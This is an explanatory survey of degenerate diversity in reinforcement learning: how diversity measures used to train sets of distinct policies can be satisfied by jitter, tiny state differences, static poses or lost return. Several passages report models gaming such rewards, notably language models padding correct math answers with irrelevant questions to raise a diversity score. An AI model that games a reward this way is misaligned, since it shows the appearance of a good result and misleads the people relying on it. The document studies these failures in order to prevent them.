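# Degenerate diversity in reinforcement learning: how a search for different policies returns trivial or useless ones

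## What diversity-seeking training asks for, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most methods end with a single way of doing the task. A smaller family of methods trains a set of agents to find several, by also rewarding them for differing from one another. These methods need a numerical measure of difference, and there are often easy ways to raise it. The agents can then score high on diversity while they all do much the same thing, or while some of them fail at the task, a result called degenerate diversity.

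### One task, many policies

In a toy task from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023), an agent starts in the top left cell of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the bottom right cell. The cell it occupies is the state, and a step in some direction is an action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state.

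Suppose the agent gets eight moves and a reward of 1 if it reaches the far corner. A policy's return is the average total reward it collects per episode, so a policy that always arrives has a return of 1 and one that arrives half the time has a return of 0.5. The agent needs all eight moves to get there, four right and four down in any order, so 70 routes have the same perfect return. Once ordinary training has found one of them, finding the other 69 would not increase the return.

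State occupancy is how often a policy visits each state. A policy that follows the top edge and then the right edge spends one ninth of its time in each of nine cells and none in the other sixteen. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by how often they visit each pair of state and action. This makes sense because a policy's return is the sum, over all pairs, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it. So if two policies have different occupancies, there is another task, with a different reward, on which one of them beats the other.

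### Why anyone wants more than one policy

One reason to train diverse policies is robustness. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a forest with several paths through it. An agent that has memorised only the shortest path gets stuck if that path is blocked, but an agent that also remembers a few slower paths can switch. The method trains a set of policies in a single environment. If the environment later changes, it tries each policy for one episode and keeps the best. Kumar et al. tested this on simulated robots faced with an obstacle, a force on one joint, or motor failure.

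Other researchers want to see what strategies exist. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) give the example of a drug that works about as well in several small doses as in one large dose. A doctor who knows the patient forgets pills would want to hear about both options. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, list molecule search and generating new designs among the uses, and their own method found six visibly different ways to win on a hard StarCraft II map. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) studies a more commercial use, with diverse agents as automated game testers for the ice hockey video game *NHL26*.

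Varied policies also make useful training partners, since an agent that has played with only one partner may play badly with a new one. And a varied set might serve as a list of what an agent could have learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert showed the way. "Visit them in the right order" and "follow the other player" both fit that training, but they lead to different behaviour when the other player visits the spheres in the wrong order. An alternative hypothesis is a goal or rule that fits the training rewards but predicts different behaviour in some new situation.

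### Three ways of writing the demand

J(π) denotes the return of a policy π, and D denotes a diversity measure, a number computed from two or more policies and meant to measure how different they are. Diversity pressure is any bonus or constraint that pushes D up during training. It usually takes one of three forms.

The weighted-bonus form adds diversity to the return:

> maximise J(π) + w · D(π, the other policies)

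Masood and Doshi-Velez use this form, with D as a statistical distance between the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of the new policy and those of the most similar earlier one. They set the weight w to 1 in every experiment. In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) add one diversity score for the whole set of policies to the sum of their returns, and a learning procedure switches the weight between 0 and 0.5 during training. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding a weighted bonus changes what counts as a good policy, so training may settle on a policy that is not even locally best at the original task.

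In the grid, suppose the existing policy follows the top and right edges, and let D be the share of a new policy's nine time steps spent in cells the existing policy never visits. A policy that goes down the left edge and along the bottom shares only the start and finish with the existing route, so its D is 7/9 and its return is 1. A policy that steps down once and then moves back and forth between two cells on the left edge until time runs out shares only the start, so its D is 8/9 and its return is 0. The totals are 1 + 7w/9 and 8w/9, so the useless policy scores higher when w is above 9. Such a weight is unreasonably large for this task, but in a task with thousands of steps, nobody knows beforehand at what weight a useless policy starts to score higher.

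The minimum-distance form turns diversity into a condition:

> maximise J(π), subject to D(π, π′) ≥ δ for every other policy π′

Fu et al. and Zhou et al. both work this way. Their methods have a threshold δ instead of a weight to tune, and δ can be set too high. Every successful route in the grid shares its start and finish with the existing one, so none can score above 7/9, or about 0.78. With δ at 0.8, only failing policies meet the condition.

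The minimum-return form swaps the two roles:

> maximise D over the whole set, subject to J(π) ≥ α · (the best known return) for every policy π

The condition is a near-optimality constraint. DOMiNO and its predecessor, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), require each policy to earn at least a share α of the best return, and the predecessor gives 0.9 as an example. Kumar and colleagues instead give the diversity reward only when a policy's return is within a fixed amount of the best. In the grid, any α above zero excludes the shuttling policy. But the constraint also excludes real strategies that have lower returns. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for games with several players, where different stable outcomes can have very different payoffs, and Fu and colleagues deliberately accept strategies with lower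 returns.

With any of the three forms, the policies can be trained jointly or sequentially. Joint training updates all the policies at once, so each must differ from others that are still changing. Sequential training freezes each finished policy and requires the next one to differ from those already found. Fu and colleagues proved that training sequentially need not lower the total return if the distance threshold is halved.

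### The measure is a proxy

The near-optimality constraint rules out the failing policy in the grid, but it does not ensure that the remaining policies differ in interesting ways. Twenty of the 70 successful routes share only the start and finish with the existing one, so they all score 7/9. One of them follows the second row and then the fourth column, staying within one cell of the existing route. The route around the opposite edge gets the same score, so maximising the score does not favour it.

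This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies proxy rewards, which track the true objective across some policies but not all. Optimising such a proxy tends to help at first, then hurt once training reaches policies for which the correlation no longer holds, a pattern the paper reports in a wide range of environments. The paper covers task rewards, so applying its result to diversity measures is an inference, but a diversity measure D is just as much a stand-in for what the user wants. Among policies that weren't trained to differ, a high D may well go with a real difference in strategy, but training for diversity favours whatever raises D most easily.

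A diversity reward is often easier to collect than a task reward because it arrives more often. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), a paper on generating training data for robots, describes a diversity reward that arrives at every step, while the task reward may arrive only on success. The diversity reward comes from a classifier that tries to identify which behaviour produced a given state. The classifier does this poorly in unfamiliar states, so an agent that explores immediately loses reward and earns more by staying where it is. The agent may also learn to reach for several different wrong targets.

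Sometimes the flaw is visible in the formula used to measure diversity. Parker-Holder and colleagues give a small task with five distinct optimal policies, which they represent as points: four at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and one in the middle. The middle point is √2 from each corner, so its distances to the other points add up to about 5.7. If a second copy of one corner policy replaces it, the distances add up to 0 + 2 + 2 + 2√2, or about 6.8. A measure based on average pairwise distance therefore gives four policies and a duplicate a higher score than five different policies. Parker-Holder and colleagues instead propose using the determinant of a table of similarities between the policies, which is geometrically a volume and drops to zero when two policies coincide.

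Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found the same problem with a language model, where the policy is the model's rule for producing text. They asked the model to recommend a city and rewarded the average pairwise distance between its answers. Two cities dominated the 100 answers they sampled. Rewarding the determinant instead gave a much broader spread of cities.

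The best illustration of the proxy argument comes from training on school mathematics problems with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model trained for determinant diversity learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant material, such as an unrelated exam question. Chen and colleagues tried to block this by scaling the diversity term by how similar each response was to the prompt. The model then added material that was superficially connected to the prompt, such as a new question about Bobby's dog after one about Bobby's lunch breaks. The padding went away only when a separate model graded the whole response. Chen and colleagues give examples of the padding but no count, so it is unclear how common it was.

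Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. When they gave a diversity bonus to all answers to mathematics problems, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty reduced the length, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. This is slightly at odds with the padding that Chen and colleagues saw in correct answers. Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and reduce its weight during training, which may partly explain the difference.

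A more radical response is to stop rewarding difference for its own sake. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a single choice between actions A and B, which each give a reward of 1, and C, which gives 0. One type of bonus multiplies the reward of each sampled action by its average distance from the other samples. With two samples, and a distance of 1 whenever they differ, a policy that always plays A scores 0 because its samples never differ, while a policy that plays A half the time and C half the time scores 1/4. An even mix of A and B still ranks highest, at 1/2, but training has to pass through policies that the bonus ranks wrongly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose training on a range of possible rewards instead, so that varied behaviour is rewarded because different actions are best under different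 rewards. The hard question then becomes how to specify that range, which is left to the user.

### What counts as degenerate

Degenerate diversity occurs when a set of policies scores high on the diversity measure, but the policies don't differ in ways that matter to the user or can't do the task competently. Finding only one kind of policy is a different failure, and it is easier to detect because the diversity score is low. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) report in *Trajectory First* that existing methods often under-explore in robot manipulation, where a new strategy may need an entirely new sequence of contacts with an object.

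Which policies count as degenerate depends on what the user wants them for. Two dosing schedules that leave a patient equally well are the same to someone who looks only at the outcome, but the difference is useful to a clinician. A slow path through the forest is a poor result until the fast one is blocked. A policy that exploits a bug spoils a study of strategy, but it is what a game tester hopes to find. Fu and colleagues vary their measure of difference by domain, comparing simulated humanoids by the forces in their joints and football teams by the route the ball takes between players.

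"Degenerate diversity" is also only a descriptive label. Researchers write of misleading diversity scores, degenerate solutions or visually indistinguishable policies, but these phrases have no agreed formal definition. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no consensus even on how to formulate the search for distinct solutions, and GX-Chen and colleagues were still proposing a new formulation in 2026.

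The main failures are below. They can overlap: a policy that exploits a bug may also lose return.

| Failure | How it raises the score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same outcome by different actions | Actions count as different even when they change nothing | An idle football player makes random moves far from the ball |
| Tiny state differences | Neighbouring states count as fully different | Two routes run side by side, one cell apart |
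| Irrelevant features | Some part of the state varies without bearing on the task | A robot walks the same way with a lamp switched on or off |
| Environment exploits | A flaw in the simulator opens up unusual states | An agent slips through a wall that should be solid |
| Lost return | Failing at the task leaves more room to differ | A robot arm reaches for several wrong targets |
| Deliberate failure with the wrong partner | Policies look distinct because they play badly together | An agent recognises a stranger and stops cooperating |

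## Different actions, same outcome

A direct way to compare two policies is to put them in the same state and check whether they choose the same action. Many diversity measures do this across many states and average the results. These measures go wrong when different actions have the same effect, as with action jitter, because the score rises even though the outcome doesn't change.

### How the measures work

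Fu and colleagues cover the whole family with one formula:

> D(π₁, π₂) = the average, over states s, of d( π₁(· | s), π₂(· | s) )

Here π₁(· | s) is the set of probabilities that policy 1 gives to the possible actions in state s, and d measures how far apart two such sets are. The user also has to choose which states to average over, such as the states that the two policies visit.

One common choice for d is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

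> KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) · log( π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s) )

It is zero if the two policies behave identically in state s, and infinite if policy 1 sometimes takes an action that policy 2 never takes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each policy with the average of the two:

> JS(π₁, π₂) = ½ KL(π₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(π₂ ‖ m), where m = ½π₁ + ½π₂

For two policies it cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The training method in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) adds this quantity, computed for a whole population of policies, to the reward at every time step.

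Zhou and colleagues use cross-entropy, which adds up −log π₂(a | s) over the actions that policy 1 takes in an episode. The total is large when policy 1 does things that policy 2 would rarely do. They call KL divergence the natural choice but reject it because it equals the cross-entropy minus policy 1's own entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are). Maximising KL therefore also rewards policy 1 for becoming predictable, which is usually bad for learning. However, a policy's cross-entropy with itself is its entropy, so a policy that acts at random scores as different from an exact copy of itself.

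### A worked example

Suppose a cart has two buttons, A and B, and each moves it one step forward. Policy 1 always presses A and policy 2 always presses B, for 100 steps. The average policy m presses each button half the time, so policy 1's divergence from m is 1 · log(1 / ½) = log 2. Policy 2's divergence is the same, so the Jensen-Shannon bonus, which is the average of the two, is log 2 per step, or about 69 over 100 steps. Yet under both policies the cart is in the same place at every step and collects the same rewards.

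KL divergence and cross-entropy do no better, since both are infinite. If each policy presses its usual button only 99% of the time, the KL divergence becomes finite but still adds up to about 450. Cross-entropy is about 69 even for two identical policies that press buttons at random.

Now suppose the track has a fork. One policy goes left, the other goes right, and after that both always press A. These policies differ in only one action, so their bonus is 0.69. That's one hundredth of the bonus for pressing different buttons, even though the fork is the only difference anyone would care about. A near-optimality constraint doesn't help either, since pressing B instead of A doesn't reduce the return.

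### One action is enough

Some measures compare the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of adding up differences step by step. This caps the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two policies at log 2 over an episode, so a hundred meaningless differences can't add up to 100 log 2, or about 69. But a single meaningless difference is enough to reach the maximum, because trajectories that differ in even one action count as different.

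*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some time step instead of learning a new way to walk. With 1,000 time steps, there could be 1,000 policies that each wiggle at a different moment. No two would produce the same trajectory, so the set would get the highest possible diversity score even though all the policies walk the same way. Cui and colleagues add that the problem is worse with several agents, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents.

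In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) introduced TrajeDi, a trajectory-based measure of diversity, and warned that near-identical policies could reach its maximum by differing in one action of a long sequence. They addressed this with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. When the measure evaluates time step t, an action k steps away has weight γᵏ. At γ = 1, every action counts fully and the measure is the ordinary trajectory divergence. At γ = 0, only the action at step t counts, and the measure averages the disagreements over the episode.

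For a 100-step episode with a single wiggle, changing γ from 1 to 0 cuts the score from 0.69 to about 0.007. This works well for the finger example but doesn't help with the cart, because policies that press different buttons at every step get the full log 2 at either setting.

### The grid world

Fu and colleagues tested several measures on their five-by-five grid. Policies 1 and 2 both zigzag down the diagonal, but one steps right where the other steps down. Policy 3 goes around the edge. All three have the same return, but most people would call 1 and 2 similar and 3 different.

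| Measure | Policies 1 and 2 (both diagonal) | Policies 1 and 3 (diagonal and edge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, whole trajectories (γ = 1) | log 2 | log 2 |
| Jensen-Shannon, single steps (γ = 0) | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between actions | √7 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |
| Distance between states, step by step | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
| Distance between states, best matching | 5.7 | 11.3 |

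The first two measures can't separate the pairs, and the next two rank them in the wrong order. For γ = 0, Fu and colleagues count how often the policies disagree along their routes. The routes of policies 1 and 2 keep meeting on the diagonal, where the policies take different actions, so they disagree at 8 of 16 steps. The routes of policies 1 and 3 split at the start and don't meet again until the goal. Policy 1 never visits the cells along the edge, so its actions there are arbitrary, and in this example they happen to match policy 3's. Policies 1 and 3 therefore disagree at only 2 of 16 steps, both in the starting cell.

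This problem is slightly different from the one with the two buttons. Comparing actions can overstate the difference between policies that stay close together and understate the difference between policies that move apart. Only the last two measures, which use the distance between visited states, match the intuitive order. The example is hand-built, however, so we can't tell from it how often the problem would arise in training.

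### The idle football player

Google Research Football is a simulated football game in which the learning algorithm can control a whole team. Fu and colleagues describe a player who stands at the back of the field while teammates attack. If this player starts choosing actions at random, an action-based measure can give a high diversity score, although the team's strategy hasn't changed. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are zero when both policies choose randomly in the same way, so for these measures the random choices must differ from what the earlier policy did in that situation. Designers could change the task reward to discourage idle actions, but Fu and colleagues point out that they would have to engineer this for each game.

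The idle player is an illustration without a measured score. The evidence that training exploits such actions comes from two experiments with SIPO, the method Fu and colleagues propose. SIPO trains policies one after another and rewards each new one for visiting states far from those its predecessors visited. Its two versions compute this distance differently. In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced the distance reward in one version with cross-entropy. In the second, they added every player's action to the state description in the other version.

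Each run trained four policies. The table below shows how many of the four had different passing routes, averaged over three runs. The last column shows ordinary training, repeated from different random starting points with no reward for diversity.

| Scenario | Version 1: state distance | Version 1: cross-entropy instead | Version 2: state distance | Version 2: actions added | No diversity reward |
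| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three attackers | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Counterattack, 11 players | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick, 11 players | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Cross-entropy found fewer strategies in all three scenarios. Fu and colleagues attribute this to duplicate actions in the football game, which let the policies raise their diversity score with nearly identical play. The gap in the counterattack scenario (0.7) could be noise, since there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The corner-kick result is more convincing because the cross-entropy reward did no better there than no diversity reward.

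Adding actions to the state made the results even worse. In the corner-kick scenario, all four policies used the same passing route in every run. The reason may be the formula this version of SIPO uses to rate the similarity of two states, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ² is 0.02 in football. Each player's action enters as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action. If one player switches action, one entry drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so d² grows by 2 and the similarity shrinks by a factor of e⁵⁰. Unless Fu and colleagues changed σ² for this test, a change of action by one idle player was enough to make two identical positions count as completely different.

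Adding actions did not reduce the number of strategies found in the three-attacker scenario. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of agents, which leaves less room for misleading differences. Ordinary training also found 2.7 strategies on average there without a diversity reward, so a faulty one could do less harm.

Zhou and colleagues' method, RSPO, also uses cross-entropy and did poorly in the same game. When Fu and colleagues trained ten policies in the three-attacker scenario, RSPO found 2.3 strategies and the better version of SIPO found 5.7. This is weaker evidence about cross-entropy, because RSPO also ignores the task reward on any trajectory too similar to an earlier policy. Fu and colleagues combined that filtering rule with their own state distance and got only 1.3 strategies out of four, so the filtering may explain much of RSPO's result.

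Zhou and colleagues wrote that their action bonus might focus too much on "visually indistinguishable action changes", so they added a second bonus for harder tasks. A model learns to predict the rewards along an earlier policy's trajectories, and the new policy gets a larger bonus where the prediction is wrong. This pushes the new policy towards new kinds of reward, which a different action with the same outcome doesn't produce.

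### Different routes through the same kitchen

In Overcooked, a cooperative video game, two chefs carry onions to pots, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two teams that divide this work the same way but walk around the kitchen by different routes. A chef from one team could join the other without trouble, yet measures based on action distributions classify the two teams as entirely different.

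ADAP, an earlier method that Sarkar and colleagues used for comparison, penalises each pair of policies by exp(−KL), averaged over states. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state, KL is infinite and the penalty is zero. So if two policies move the chefs in different directions in every state, they get no further reward for dividing the work differently.

The two routes, unlike the two buttons, lead to different states, because the chefs stand in different cells. The outcomes are the same only in who does which job. A measure that compares states rather than actions would therefore still count the routes as different. Sarkar and colleagues use the task reward instead, and treat two teams as different if players from one do badly with players from the other.

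Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, acknowledge that the two chefs' trajectories are different. But they argue that optimising for this difference produces a population that moves in many ways yet covers few strategies, which makes it a poor set of training partners. They instead have a language model write descriptions of different ways to play, such as a chef who only brings onions to the pot, and then turn each description into a program. They measure diversity by how far apart the descriptions are.

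Teiletche and colleagues note that varied but nonsensical descriptions would also score well, so their system generates more descriptions than it needs and keeps the best ones. It also uses screenshots and records of play to judge whether each program follows its description. In all four games tested, agents trained with these programs as partners did better with their worst unfamiliar partner than agents trained with a population-entropy bonus. In Overcooked, the average worst-case scores were 31.2 and 2.3, though the first had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. The two methods also build their partners in completely different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity measure.

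### Collapse into predictable policies, and the entropy repair

Action measures have a second side effect, which is easiest to see if we rewrite the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

> JS = entropy of the average policy − average entropy of the individual policies

The first term grows when the set as a whole uses many actions. The second term is subtracted, so the score also grows when each policy uses few actions. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) criticizes TrajeDi for this and reverses the sign of the second term in its own method, so that each policy earns a bonus for spreading out its actions.

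Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, found the same effect in a method that doesn't compute a divergence. They train one network that takes a code z as an extra input and acts as a different policy for each code. A classifier looks at a state and an action and estimates which code produced them, and the policies earn a bonus when the estimate is right. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in any state, making the codes easier to identify increases the KL divergence between the policies, so the classifier is also a measure of how much their actions differ.

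The degenerate solution is for each policy to settle on a different fixed action. The classifier can then identify every code from a single button press. Cohen and colleagues' repair, called MEDE, pays for entropy as well. At each step a policy with code z receives:

> task reward − log π(a | s, z) + log p(z | s, a)

The middle term rewards unpredictable actions, and the last term rewards policies that the classifier can identify. In the cart example, if policy 1 always presses A and policy 2 always presses B, both terms are zero. If both policies press buttons at random, the entropy term averages log 2, and the classifier term is log ½ because the classifier can do no better than chance. The sum is again zero, so pressing different buttons earns no more than pressing at random.

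A policy does gain by going somewhere else. If the two carts run on different tracks, a good classifier can identify the code from the state alone, and each policy can press buttons at random. The classifier term is then zero and the entropy term is log 2 at each step. The total over 100 steps is about 69, the same as the plain Jensen-Shannon bonus gave for jitter.

The repair is only partial, as an example with four equivalent buttons shows. Two policies that each press one fixed button still get zero per step, and two that both use all four at random get log 4 − log 2 = log 2. But two policies that split the buttons, one choosing at random between A and B and the other between C and D, also get log 2. The entropy term therefore removes the reward for collapsing onto one action, but meaningless specialisation still earns as much as no specialisation. The term also doesn't check whether the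 differences between states are interesting.

Cohen and colleagues tested MEDE on three simulated walking robots. It learned identifiable policies faster than a method whose classifier uses only states, and its returns were comparable to those of a standard entropy-based algorithm. But because MEDE is trained to make policies identifiable, a faster rise in identifiability is a good sign for the optimisation and little evidence about whether the robots walked differently.

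### When action measures are good enough

Researchers still use diversity measures that compare policies' actions. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds its populations with one such measure, TrajeDi, which Lupu and colleagues introduced five years earlier.

One reason to base a diversity bonus on actions is that a policy already outputs its action probabilities, so the bonus takes almost no extra computation and training can adjust the policy directly to increase it. Zhou and colleagues say they made the action bonus the default because it is computationally simple. State-based measures are harder to optimize because the states a policy visits also depend on the environment. Fu and colleagues therefore had to turn their state-based distance into an extra reward and let the agent learn from it by trial and error. Some action-based measures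 are also hard to use. When Fu and colleagues tried one of them, TrajeDi, in football, it failed to converge with three attackers and ran out of graphics memory with eleven players.

A better reason is that in some tasks different actions nearly always lead to different behaviour. Fu and colleagues concede that their criticism may not apply to a walking humanoid, which has a small action space and actions closely tied to its states. On that task, RSPO and one version of SIPO both had a diversity score of 0.53, while the other version of SIPO reached 0.71. The score measures the difference between joint forces, which suits a method that rewards different forces. RSPO's robots also walked badly, with an average return of 1,455 against 3,508 for the SIPO version it matched. DvD, Parker-Holder and colleagues' determinant method, also compares actions and is perhaps a better example, with a diversity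 score of 0.40 and a return of 4,498.

Fu and colleagues make a similar concession for two StarCraft maps on which the algorithm controls only two units. Both units take part in the attack, so neither can raise the score by idling. On the easy map, RSPO scored 0.032 for the variety of states visited, and the better version of SIPO scored 0.038. On the hard map, the main results list 0.070 for RSPO and 0.072 for the better version of SIPO, but an appendix lists 0.056 for RSPO, apparently because two methods' figures were swapped in one of the tables. Even 0.056 equals the score of SIPO's other version. Zhou and colleagues also found their six visibly different strategies on a hard StarCraft map.

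Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, is another favourable case. Players can pass on information through their actions, so a different action can mean something different to a partner. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *TrajeDi AAMAS poster*, trained agents to play with a pool of partners and then paired agents from separate training runs. Adding TrajeDi to the pool raised the average score of these pairs from 23.66 to 24.09, out of a possible 25. Scores with the original partner hardly changed.

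Equivalent actions make a poor catalogue of strategies, but they can be useful to an agent that has to play with unfamiliar partners. Lupu, Hu and Foerster designed a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Eight of the solutions require one particular row and one particular column. In the remaining one, the first column gives the full reward with either of two rows, which makes this solution safe to play with a stranger. TrajeDi rewards a pair of policies for differing, while a third agent is trained to play well with both. Only the two interchangeable rows meet both goals at full reward. Across 50 such pairs, the third agents reliably found this solution and worked perfectly with agents from other runs. Without TrajeDi, agents from different runs did only slightly better than chance together.

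### Rewording in language models

For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. Starting a sentence with "so" instead of "therefore" is then a different action, even if the argument that follows is the same. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) write in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that entropy bonuses often produce this kind of local variation rather than attempts that differ in meaning. This is one reason they give for their own method, which scores several attempts together by multiplying their average reward by a measure of their diversity, so a varied set of failures scores zero. In two families of grid-world tasks and a set of creativity tasks, their method solved more problems when it had several attempts. The method works with any diversity measure, but the user has to supply one. If that measure compares wording, four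 paraphrases of one correct answer will still count as four different answers.

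## Differences too small to matter

Comparing the states that policies visit avoids the problem with the two buttons, since the cart is in the same place whichever one the agent presses. But many state-based measures capture only whether the states differ, not by how much, so a robot can score as well by leaning slightly left or right as by walking in different directions.

### Rewarding skills that a classifier can recognise

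A common way to reward different states resembles Cohen and colleagues' method, with one policy that receives a code z, but the classifier sees only states and not actions. The policy's behaviour with one particular code is called a skill. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which needs no task reward:

1. Draw a code at random and keep it for the whole episode.
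2. Let the policy act with that code and record the states it visits.
3. Train a classifier q(z | s) to guess the code from a state.
4. Reward the policy for visiting states in which the classifier guesses correctly.

DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", works this way.

The procedure approximately maximises the mutual information between codes and states:

> I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at a state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term depends on the true probability of each code given a state, which is too hard to compute, so the classifier's estimate takes its place:

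> I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + average of log q(z | s)

This is called a variational lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. This divergence is never negative, and it shrinks as the classifier improves, which brings the bound closer to the true value.

With N equally likely codes, H(Z) is log N, and the policy's reward at each step is log N + log q(z | s). For four skills, the reward is 0 when the classifier gives the right code a probability of 25%, which is chance, and 1.28 when the probability is 90%. At 100%, the reward is log 4, about 1.39, which is the highest average any behaviour can reach.

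### Why size doesn't count

Suppose a robot on a straight track has two skills, one that stops a centimetre to the left of the start and one that stops a centimetre to the right. The classifier can identify both, so the objective reaches its maximum of log 2. If the skills instead stop ten metres to either side, the objective is still log 2.

Mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation of the states. If someone multiplies all positions by 1,000, a classifier can divide by 1,000 and make the same guesses as before. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) explain that this is because mutual information is defined as a KL divergence, which compares probabilities and doesn't account for the distance between states.

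Noise makes the size of the difference matter a little, up to a point. If random errors shift the robot's final position by about a centimetre, the classifier will often confuse skills that aim one centimetre left and right. If they aim three centimetres to either side, it is correct about 99.9% of the time. The score is then nearly 0.69, and aiming ten metres to either side can add only about 0.01.

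*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a 10 × 10 grid and four skills. If each skill moves the agent to a different neighbouring cell, the classifier can identify all four skills and the mutual information is log 4, though the agent has explored only four of the hundred cells. Skills that each reached a different corner, eight to ten moves from a start near the centre, would also score log 4.

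Some methods use the equivalent formula H(S) − H(S | Z). Visiting more states raises H(S), but the second term cancels the gain. If each skill visits all the cells in its own quarter of the grid equally often, H(S) is log 100 and H(S | Z) is log 25, so the difference is again log 4. Laskin and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way may explore at first, but can return to the neighbouring cells once the classifier is accurate.

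More skills raise the maximum and require more distinguishable states. With 100 skills, the agent would have to assign one to each cell, which Laskin and colleagues describe as memorising the environment. But on a robot with continuous joint angles, even a very large number of skills could all be postures that differ only slightly.

Large differences score just as well as small ones, so none of this explains why training would prefer the small ones. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that training settles on whichever maximum is easiest to reach. Holding a posture is easier to learn than walking, and it produces predictable states that are easier to classify. The classifier's poor guesses in unfamiliar states, described earlier, also discourage the agent from leaving familiar ones.

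### Robots that learn to pose

Park and colleagues tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each code was a pair of numbers, and the classifier predicted a point μ(s) in the same two-dimensional space. The reward was then, up to a constant:

> −½ ‖z − μ(s)‖²

The policy can maximise this by using a different set of joint angles for each code, which μ only has to read off. DIAYN learned roughly that, taking various postures on the spot. So did DADS, a related method that predicts the next state from the current state and the code. Neither method learned to walk when the codes had five numbers instead of two.

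Park and colleagues also measured the distance between the first and last state of an episode, after rescaling the state variables to make them comparable. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, DIAYN and DADS produced smaller distances than a policy that acts at random. This is strong evidence that the objective causes the small distances, since a method that merely failed to learn should produce about the same distances as random actions.

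In another test, Park and colleagues trained eight HalfCheetah skills and then a controller that chose among them to jump over hurdles. With DIAYN or DADS, the controller did worse using skills trained for 2 million episodes than using skills trained for 500,000.

Laskin and colleagues found the same static behaviour on two other simulated robots, and they cite earlier work that described DIAYN's skills as "yoga" poses. They suggest that DIAYN's behaviour was more varied in its original tests because episodes ended when the robot lost its balance, which gave the agent a hint about the task. When episodes ended this way for a one-legged hopping robot, DIAYN collected more task reward than a curiosity-based method, but an agent trained on a constant reward of 1 per step collected more than either. When episodes had a fixed length, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent both collected almost none.

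But static skills aren't always useless. Laskin and colleagues trained skills for 2 million steps without a task reward, then trained the agent for 100,000 steps on a particular task. The table gives average returns for DIAYN, their own method CIC, and the same underlying learning algorithm without skill training.

| Task | No skill training | DIAYN | CIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged robot, run | 325 | 158 | 486 |
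| Two-legged robot, walk | 748 | 498 | 885 |
| Four-legged robot, stand | 392 | 851 | 761 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 236 | 660 | 595 |
| Robot arm, reach top left | 116 | 19 | 153 |

DIAYN's skills worsened the performance of the two-legged robot and the arm but greatly improved that of the four-legged robot, where they beat CIC's skills at standing and jumping. A robot that can hold many poses may already be able to do much of what standing requires, though this wouldn't explain the jumping result.

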